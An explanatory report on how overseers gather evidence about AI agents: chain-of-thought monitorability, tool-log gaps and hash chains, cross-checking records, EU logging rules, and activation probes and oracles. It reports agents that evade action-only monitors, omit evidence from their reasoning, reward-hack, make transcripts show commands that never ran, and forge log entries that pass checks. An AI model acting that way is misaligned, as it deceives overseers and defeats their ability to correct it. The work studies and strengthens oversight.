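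O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, though he accepts that it isn't always reliable. The restriction also limits what customers can conclude from OpenAI's research. The company's own monitors generally read everything an agent writes, so their success doesn't show that a customer could do as well with a summary.

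Even the raw text needs careful reading, because innocent-looking reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Brodsky reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026).

### Control over what gets written

A model could defeat monitoring by deliberately leaving things out of its reasoning, but early in 2026 this looked difficult. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues asked 13 models to solve problems while following an instruction about how to reason, such as to think about genetics without using the word "chromosome" or to write only in lowercase letters. The models followed such instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They were much better at following similar instructions in their final answers.

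When models broke an instruction about how to write their reasoning, they had usually understood it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes models that noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Telling a model that it was being monitored slightly increased its control.

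These tests measure a model's ability to obey a user's harmless request, which may differ from its ability to hide a plan of its own. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability scores across 12 models. How closely the two were related depended on which instruction the models had followed and what the monitor was looking for, so a low controllability score is reassuring but can't replace a test of the monitor.

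The effect of training is also less clear than it first seemed. In the early 2026 study, one small open model became more than ten times worse at controlling its reasoning as it trained on maths problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found in November that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or with training on text that other models wrote. The findings are compatible, because the first came from a single training run, but it would be unwise to expect more training to keep reasoning honest.

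### What models no longer need to write

Wang and colleagues also found that models with lower perplexity after initial training, meaning that they were better at predicting text, could solve harder problems without a chain of thought. Some changes to model architecture had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. Developers can't easily avoid the problem, since the main aim of initial training is to make models better at predicting text.

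In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on maths problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

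*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The answer was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though Astra did so well that the tasks could barely measure its limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

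The working-memory argument still holds for long enough problems, but they now have to be much longer than before. If a plan would take a person ten minutes to work out, an overseer could once expect it to leave some trace in the text. That is no longer a safe expectation with Astra. Maths problems are only a rough guide to how much scheming a model could do unseen, but there is little reason to think the extra capacity is confined to maths.

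OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. Its reasoning was often shorter, and OpenAI found that it would "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and Korbak's co-author on the 2025 joint paper, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

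The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified things out of their reasoning, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to leave these things out, and the institute has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the technical report, say some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

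According to 凤凰网, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But overseers can't rely only on watching what agents do, because the institute found that recent models evade monitors that see only actions more often than earlier models did.

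## What do tool logs record that the model did not write?

If models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, overseers need a better record of what models do. The tool log is the obvious place to start, but the harness that writes it is a program that someone designed and that has bugs. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record, so an outsider who doubted it would have had nothing to compare it with.

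### From a tool call to a log entry

Suppose the web shop's owner asks the agent to email the 40 customers who got their discount twice. The agent writes a script called `notify.py` and asks to run it. The request then passes through several programs:

1. The model provider's server sends the harness the text of the tool call.
2. The harness works out which tool and which inputs the text names. It may refuse the call or ask the owner for permission.
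3. The harness passes the command to the tool, in this case the shell, which runs typed commands.
4. The operating system starts Python, which runs the script and reads the customer list.
5. The script connects to the shop's mail service and hands over the emails.
6. The script prints "Done, 40 emails sent" and ends.
7. The harness collects this text and the exit code, logs them with the command, and sends the text to the model.

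Suppose also that the mail service refused two of the addresses and the script ignored the refusals. Whether an overseer finds out depends on where the recording happens:

| Recorder | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | The command, its caption, the printed text and the exit code | Anything the script did without printing it |
| A proxy, which passes messages between harness and tool and keeps a copy | The request as the tool received it, and the reply | What the tool did in between, and calls that took another route |
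| The operating system | That Python started, and which files it read and wrote | What the owner asked for and what the emails said |
| The mail service | 38 accepted emails and two refusals, with addresses and times | Whether an agent or a person sent them, and any email sent another way |

Only the mail service's record shows the two refusals. It is also the record furthest from the agent, and the shop owner may have to ask another company for it.

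Real logs have lost calls at the second step. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. It also saves no record when it refuses a call because of an invalid input. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although nobody had tampered with anything. The refused calls never ran, so the log was still accurate about what had happened to the computer. But it would have misled an overseer who wanted to know what the model had tried to do, and it showed no sign of a gap.

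A tool log can also include output the model never saw, because the harness may shorten long output before passing it to the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. They recommend keeping separate records of each component's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can tell a mistake by the model from a fault in the software around it.

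Recording in the operating system avoids relying on the harness. Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program or open a file. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a recorder in the kernel. In their test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that collects events from agent software set up to report to it, recorded the agent's side but did not trace the activity past the file. Agent-Warden traced it into the second program in every run, because it had marked the file and the mark passed to any program that read it. It slowed the computers by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

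That was one scripted chain of events, and Langfuse could have followed it too if both programs had been set up to report to Langfuse. But an agent can write a new program at any moment, and nobody will have set that program up to report. Agent-Warden has gaps too. It doesn't follow network connections, so it would record `notify.py` reading the customer list but wouldn't record it sending the emails. It also misses some less common ways of reading a file, and it doesn't record the prompt.

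### Montreal and Ashburn

An overseer can compare the records of two recorders in different places. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, a design from Oracle, does this with an agent that investigates faults in company databases. The agent keeps its own record of each step, with fields for what it intended, which tool it called with which inputs, what it observed and what it concluded. In one step of the paper's main example, the agent sets out to check which machines are accepting connections, notes that the third is not, and concludes that it has found the immediate cause of the fault but not the underlying one.

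Meanwhile three other programs record what the agent does:

- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and reply. The agent can't tell the wrapper from the real server.
- A hook in the shell logs each command just before it runs.
- A background program logs files that appear, change or disappear in the agent's working folders.

The agent can read these logs but can't change them. After the session, a program called the reconciler matches them against the steps the agent reported, to find calls the agent left out and steps it made up. When a step has a matching call, the reconciler compares the tool name and inputs. In the paper's example, it should catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request contained `region=Ashburn`. Someone who read only the agent's steps might conclude from an empty result that nothing was wrong in Montreal, even though the agent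 had searched Ashburn.

The reconciler can detect this error without determining why the agent wrote "Montreal", but it can't determine which region the agent should have searched. The agent may have queried the right region and misreported it, or queried the wrong one and reported the intended one.

The comparison is easy only if the mistake is in a field that both records share. An agent might copy `region=Ashburn` correctly into the inputs field but write "search Montreal" in the intention field. The inputs would then match, and somebody would have to compare the stated intention with the region parameter to find the mistake. The reconciler also combines its findings into a fidelity score between 0 and 1 for each investigation. A long investigation with one search in the wrong region could score well even if that search decided the outcome, so an overseer should read the list of mismatches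 as well as the score.

The three recorders also leave gaps, even when combined. The shell hook would log `python notify.py` as one command, whatever the script did, and because it logs commands before they run, it can't show whether they worked. The file watcher would not record the script reading the customer list. The paper describes a planned evaluation of the design but has no results yet, so nobody knows how often agents' steps and the intercepted calls disagree in practice.

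### What makes a second record independent?

A second record is a good check on an agent if something outside the agent's control wrote it, it contains every relevant event, and nobody altered it afterwards. A record can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Whether a log is independent depends on who controls it and whom the overseer distrusts. A shop owner who runs a harness on their own computer can usually treat its log as independent of the model, unless the model's commands can reach the log or the harness. They did during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when some agents made their transcripts display commands that had not run. A customer in a dispute with an agent's supplier has a different problem, because the supplier wrote or chose the harness. Records from the company that runs the model may then be useful evidence. When Dai and colleagues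 retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, every copy matched their own record exactly.

It is harder to establish that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The paper first narrows this to a claim an auditor can check, that in March a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment of every external email with an attachment before the agent sent it. Three records are relevant to the claim, and each is written by a different system: the agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs approvals, and the firm's mail gateway logs every delivery.

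The auditor looks up each logged email at the gateway to check that the agent sent it, and looks up each gateway delivery in the agent's log to check that the log is complete. In the example, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper therefore classes the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it. It also classes as undecidable an email whose approval may have been in an hour of server logs that the firm lost while moving its storage. Reporting a violation there would be a mistake, since the approval may have existed.

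A short proof in the paper shows why the agent's log could never be enough to check the firm's claim. It compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email c without approval and doesn't log it. The firm's claim is true in only one version, but the agent's log is identical in both, so no method that reads only this log can determine which version happened.

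A claim that a model sent no unapproved emails is much easier to refute than to support. One unapproved email refutes it, provided the log of approvals is complete. To support it, an auditor needs a record that would have shown any unapproved email, and even the gateway doesn't record emails that bypass it.

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on real harnesses. They kept a second record, which they call a ledger, at two points that a harness can't avoid: its exchanges with the model, and the programs it starts and files it changes. They then removed, rewrote or invented one item in each of 66 harness logs. Comparing the logs with the ledger exposed 64 of the changes. In 84 unaltered logs, the comparison reported no false additions, and the only omissions it reported were calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.

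The researchers fixed the rules for this comparison in advance, but they drew on an earlier round in which their preset rules raised false alarms on 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last output of a session is never sent back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the ledger of exchanges with the model. After the researchers added exceptions, one false alarm remained. Auditors should therefore expect to spend some time learning what an unfamiliar harness's logs normally look like.

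### A log that nobody altered

Companies often advertise logs as tamper-proof, usually because a hash chain protects them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. In a simplified version, an agent logs three emails and the number of pages attached to each. For each email, the program multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the number of pages, and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint.

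| Entry | Pages | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to Ana | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Email to Ben | 40 | 3 × 12 + 40 = 76 | 76 |
| Email to Carol | 25 | 3 × 76 + 25 = 253 | 53 |

If someone later changes Ben's 40 pages to 41, his fingerprint should be 77 and Carol's should be 56. The stored values are still 76 and 53, so the mismatch reveals the change. It is easy to find different numbers that give the same fingerprints under this toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with the hash functions that real systems use.

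Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every fingerprint. The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint, 53, to someone outside the company, who can later check that the log still ends with it. The harness can also sign entries with a secret key, which proves that whoever holds the key wrote them.

These checks can't catch a log that was wrong from the start. Suppose the agent also sent Dan a seven-page email and the harness never logged it. The fingerprints are still 12, 76 and 53, the signature is valid, and the outsider's copy matches. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and making it falsify its log while it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the ledger exposed the falsification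 every time.

A second record can also contain the same falsehood as the first. In another experiment, the researchers changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached either the model or the log. The false result therefore also appeared in the half of the ledger drawn from the model's exchanges. But the other half had recorded the test program's own exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The exit code helped because it reached the ledger by a different route from the false output. It would not have helped in the web shop case, where the model had written the program that set the exit code.

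### Looking at the result

An overseer can also do an end-state check, which ignores the agent's account of its work and examines what the agent changed. At the web shop, a €50 basket with a 10 per cent discount should cost €45, but the shop applies the discount twice and charges €40.50. The owner can place the same order on a test copy of the shop before and after the agent's work. If the price goes from €40.50 to €45, the agent has fixed that case, regardless of which tests it ran or what it wrote about them.

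The order placed beforehand matters, because a correct price afterwards might only mean that this basket never had the problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, from before, during and after an agent uses it. They also point out that the agent's log may lack these details. A log of browser screenshots, for example, may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

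An end-state check covers only what the overseer thinks to examine. The agent might have fixed the price by switching off every other discount in the shop, and checking a single basket wouldn't reveal that. The end state also doesn't show what the agent did along the way. If it had copied the customer list to an outside server, the basket would still cost €45.

Dai and colleagues measured how much the end state leaves out by asking language models which fault an agent had been working on. Models that saw only the final code named the fault in at most 17 per cent of runs. When given the harness's log, the output of the failing test and the list of code changes, they named it in 74 to 91 per cent. The basket is better evidence than any log of whether the discount works, but an overseer deciding whether to give the agent access to customer data needs the log as well.

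### Somebody designed the log

Even a complete and unaltered log contains only what its designer chose to record. In *What Counts as Scientific Data?* (2015), the philosopher Sabina Leonelli argues that data are made rather than given. A photograph of a bison herd, for example, depends on the camera, where the observer stood and what interested them. In her view, anything counts as data if people can pass it around and treat it as possible evidence for a claim, so the same object may be data for one purpose and not for another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Longino goes as far as to say that even data in their original state reflect researchers' values and theories.

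Agent-Warden is a good test of this view because it records from the kernel, which seems as close to bare fact as a log can get. Cui and colleagues chose to record only operations that succeeded. This makes sense for tracing where data went, since a program that fails to open a file gets no data from it. But if the system refused an agent's attempt to open the payroll file, Agent-Warden would not record the attempt, which might be the event that matters most to an overseer looking for bad intentions.

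When an influenced program ends, Agent-Warden also marks the program that started it as influenced by the agent, even if no data passed between them. The designers chose this rule to avoid losing track of short-lived programs, and they accept that it will produce some false links. An "influenced" label in this log therefore partly reflects a cautious assumption.

Designers also choose how much detail a log records. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) contrasts systems that trace events over long periods with debugging tools, which run briefly and so can record as much as every request a program makes to the kernel. At that level of detail, running `notify.py` would probably produce thousands of entries, none of them labelled "emailed the customers". A person or program would have to group the entries and name the groups, which would reintroduce interpretation.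 A less detailed log is easier to read because its designer has already chosen the groups and their names.

The agent also chooses other names in the log, including those of its files. In Agent-Warden's test, the script renamed `intermediate_config.tmp` to `target_cpuinfo`, which looks like the name of a standard Linux file that describes the computer's processor. A reader searching the log by file name could easily have missed the connection. Agent-Warden still tracked the file because it uses the kernel's internal record of a file, which stays the same when the name changes. Overseers can avoid relying on the agent's names elsewhere too, for example by identifying a test suite by a fingerprint of its contents.

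An engineer's choices shape what a log records, but the engineer made them before the session and applied them to every session, whereas the model's report can be shaped by what went wrong and what the user hoped to hear. A log that omits failed attempts, for example, does so whether the agent was careful or careless. This advantage shrinks if an agent learns what the log leaves out. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to write a false entry that would pass. The model repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and all 35 attempts of this kind succeeded until the researchers changed the rules.

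Tool logs are least informative about an agent's reasons. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes two hypothetical runs in which the agent checks whether a database is accepting connections. In one run it makes the check because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and in the other because it has recognised a code in the error message. The tool calls are identical, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the agent with a different fault would want to know which reason led to the check. The agent can state its reason, but then the overseer is again relying on the agent's own account. The overseer may be able to test the stated reason by changing the error message and seeing whether the agent still makes the same check.

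### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The recorded events must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. Logs from systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, must include at least when somebody used the system, which database it searched, which input data produced a match, and who verified the result.

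These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that postponed them took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary:

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
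| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU product safety law covers | 2 August 2028 |

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. One that ranks job applicants probably is, while one that sets discounts in a web shop probably isn't.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* objects that Article 12 requires logs without specifying which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A provider could record events throughout a system's life in a log that only its own harness writes, leaving a regulator no second record to check it against. Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. As of September 2026, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. The paper recommends that such guidance name a second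 writer, such as a mail gateway, for every type of action with serious consequences, and that companies routinely compare the two records.

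## Do a model's internal activations offer evidence it has not put into words?

The web shop's log shows that the agent ran its own script instead of the test suite. It doesn't show whether the model noticed the difference, and the model may not have written about it. An overseer with access to the model itself can look for evidence in its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word.

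For every token in a session, each layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation vector, which the next layer takes as its input. The model needs these intermediate results to produce its next word. They aren't addressed to anyone, whereas a closing report is a message to the user and even a chain of thought is text that somebody may read.

A model's activations depend only on the text so far and on what the model does with it, so anyone who has the model and the full text of a session can recompute them. The overseer can already read the text, so the only new information in the activations is what the model added, such as a fact it learned in training or a conclusion it didn't write down.

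Developers want this evidence more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and gives this as a reason for urgency. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, lists activations as one of five sources of evidence for oversight. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

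An overseer learns nothing from the numbers in a model's activations until somebody interprets them, just as Duhem's visitor learned nothing from watching the spot of light. Researchers can interpret them with a probe, which scores them on one question chosen in advance, or with a language model that describes them in words.

### A probe and its labels

A probe is a simple classifier. For an activation vector with the numbers a₁ to aₙ, it computes

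score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

and flags the session if the score is above zero. The coefficients w determine how much each number counts, and b sets the threshold. Researchers get both from labelled examples. One simple method is to average the activations for each label and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose that activation vectors had only two numbers, and that an overseer had labelled four sessions:

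| Session | Label | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheated on its tests | (3, 1) | 3.5 |
| 2 | Cheated on its tests | (5, 1) | 9.5 |
| 3 | Honest | (1, 2) | −4.5 |
| 4 | Honest | (1, 4) | −8.5 |

The average is (4, 1) for cheating and (1, 3) for honesty, so the coefficients are 4 − 1 = 3 and 1 − 3 = −2. The score has to be zero halfway between the averages, at (2.5, 2), so b is −3.5. A new session with the activation (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 − 3.5 = 1.5, and the probe flags it.

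The overseer's interpretation enters through the labels. If a test had failed in both sessions where the agent cheated and in neither of the honest ones, the same coefficients would separate failed tests from passed ones equally well. The overseer couldn't tell from the four examples whether the probe detects cheating or failed tests, and the probe might flag an honest agent whenever a test fails.

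This kind of confusion can reverse a probe's readings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect what is true from a model's activations, even when the model says something false. The paper scores them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, while probes trained only on truthful contexts scored near zero, meaning they ranked almost every pair backwards.

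The probe likely failed because, when a model always answers truthfully, what it is about to say matches the truth, so a probe can learn to detect the upcoming answer instead of the truth. The mixed examples showed that the model still represented the truth, though an overseer who had only the failing probe might have concluded that it did not.

Probes for deception depend just as heavily on their examples. A common method is to run a model under two opposite instructions, such as to be honest and to deceive, and train the probe to separate the results. Earlier probes of this kind sometimes flagged responses that weren't deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in how well the probes worked. The best single probe for all types of deception raised the score by only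 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the researchers chose, with hindsight, the best probe for each type. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

Researchers can also change how they represent the activations before training a probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes generalize better to new datasets when researchers express the activations in terms of the roles a model can play, instead of using the raw numbers.

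### A signal for cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe for reward hacking, in which a model games the score for a task instead of doing it. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used simple synthetic code samples and found the signal by subtracting averages, as in the invented example.

To find out what the signal meant, the researchers looked for the internet texts that triggered it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The researchers had started from code samples, and neither text is one, so the signal responds to something more general. A person still had to read the texts and decide what they had in common. The texts also only describe cheating, and a monitor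 has to detect actual cheating.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise far beyond their training examples and catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss. In tests of three open models on three benchmarks, the company also found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. It includes copying a memorised solution, which most people would call cheating, but also recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests, which a careful programmer might do.

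Each probe reading takes only a little arithmetic on numbers the model has already computed. This matters because companies have to check so many transcripts. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million of them.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both adopted probes to catch misuse by people. Anthropic's probes check for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's check for requests to help with cyberattacks. Known tricks for getting round safeguards still succeed more than 1 per cent of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. Examples are harder to label for an overseer of agents, because a model's unstated intention does not appear in the text the way a user's dangerous request does.

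### Asking a second model

A probe can answer only the question its maker trained it on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a tool that takes questions in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training in answering questions about activations. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers run the overseen model on some text and record its activations at one layer.
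2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with placeholder tokens in front of it.
3. While the oracle reads the placeholders, the software adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own.
4. The oracle answers the question in words.

In the third step, the software first scales the recorded vector v to the length of the oracle's own vector h at that position:

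new h = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

The oracles trained on about a million examples. In some, they answered questions about the instructions a model had received or about a text it had read. In others, they predicted the words that came just before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on twenty versions of a Google model that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. It was still wrong about four times in five, and it gives an answer even when it has little information, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. On one of the study's three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's ordinary output did better than the oracle.

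### What the describer already knew

Suppose a describing model reads the web shop agent's activations and writes, "The assistant knows that this is not the real test suite." It may have read this directly from the activations. It may also have reconstructed the session's text from them and inferred from that text that `check_cart.py` isn't the suite. Or it may have based the claim on a pattern learned in training, that agents often skip tests. The overseer learns something about what the agent's model registered only in the first case.

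In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for the other two possibilities using questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A model answered the questions from the overseen model's activations. As a control, the same model answered them without the activations, using the text that the overseen model had read.

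| Model | Correct answers from activations | Correct answers from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 68% |

The describers' good scores were therefore no evidence that they had read anything beyond the text. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This two-step method matched or beat the describer on four of the six kinds of question. When a describer had knowledge that the overseen model lacked, the describer made up answers from its own knowledge.

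These results show only that the earlier tests couldn't have revealed anything extra in the activations, not that there is nothing extra. Karvonen and colleagues used a better test, adapted from one by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues. They trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, board game and so on. Then they recorded the activations while a model read only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", and asked an oracle about her favourite food. Neither the sentence nor the oracle's training contained the answer.

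The oracles for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained versions, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles therefore recovered some of the models' unstated knowledge but missed most of it, since the models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves activation oracles by giving them activations from several layers and training them on text that the overseen model wrote. But according to the paper, oracles remain hard to evaluate because they can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text.

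The describer is usually a copy of the overseen model, so it is a poor choice for an overseer who wants an independent description. But an unrelated model may not be able to read the activations. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, it got about 8 per cent of answers right, compared with 61 per cent for Llama reading the same layer. Better training might narrow this gap.

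### There and back again in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that includes a check on its own descriptions. One copy of the model turns an activation into text. A second copy receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation:

original activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards both copies for bringing the reconstruction closer to the original. Nobody knows what an activation means, so, as with the first thermometers, nobody has the true value to compare a reading with. But a program can measure how far the reconstruction is from the original, since both are lists of numbers.

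A description can produce a close reconstruction without being true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, the two copies could come to use a phrase that lets the second copy produce the right numbers but means something else to a person. A description could also score well by repeating the prompt, since the activation depends on the prompt.

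The designers also influence the form of the descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reprints the tool's standard prompt, which addresses the describing copy as "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation" and tells it to write each explanation as two or three snippets of text, so the copy has to fit whatever it finds into that form.

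The descriptions became more informative during training, but they sometimes include invented details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. A reader can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

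One such theme was that Claude had recognised a test without mentioning it:

| What Claude was working on | How often the descriptions indicated that it recognised a test |
|---|---|
| A coding test with opportunities to do damage | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to share them | Under 1% |

The low figure for real conversations shows that the describing copy of Claude doesn't label everything a test. But it doesn't settle which copy recognised the benchmark. If the describing copy can reconstruct a problem's text from the activation, it may recognise the problem itself. Giving another copy only the text and asking whether it looks like a test would show how much of the 26 per cent depends on the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also supported their case studies with other interpretability techniques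 and by varying the prompts, so the finding doesn't rest on the descriptions alone.

Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had given a hidden motivation. This motivation made the model do dozens of odd things, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors who had the descriptions worked out the motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data behind it. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

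### Checking the new instrument

The hidden motivation and the secret words serve the same purpose as the known letters on Hacking's microscope grid. But a microscope that shows metal letters correctly may still distort a cell. Karvonen and colleagues warn that each of their models had only a few implanted changes, while ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

It also helps to vary the thing being measured and keep everything else the same, as Robert Wood did when he removed the prism. This is difficult with activations because a model always produces the same ones for the same text, so an experimenter who keeps the text fixed has to change the model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models that had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran the original and altered models on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference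 between their activations. Whatever the oracle found couldn't come from the prompt alone, since both models received the same one. On average, an auditing agent using the oracle's answers identified the subject of the bad advice but did not detect that anything was wrong with the model.

An overseer could also compare a probe with a description. A probe depends on its labels and a description on the describer's habits, so a mistake in one wouldn't normally appear in the other. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence if both were responding to something obvious in the prompt. In that case, a monitor that reads only the text should agree too, and the activations would have added little.

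### How far developers rely on these readings

A complete account of how a model works would make many of these checks easier. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to produce one by breaking models into components and explaining how those interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had proved difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

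Translating activations into text has worked better. In May, Anthropic still thought its autoencoders took too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, since they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. By December, according to Lindsey, the company was using tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

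That seems right, given how often the tools miss a secret that researchers have planted. The tools are more useful for deciding where to look. If a description suggests that the web shop's agent knew it was running the wrong script, the overseer can check the log for the real test suite, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. As with a chain of thought, finding nothing suspicious in a description is only weak evidence of honesty.

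Investigators of a serious incident may have no activations to examine. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no occurrence of "activation" or "interpretability". OpenAI's own report didn't contain the words either. METR wrote that it couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Recomputing activations requires the model as well as the transcripts, so a developer that wants to examine activations after an incident has to keep the model available.

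## Who reads the evidence, and whose view do they adopt?

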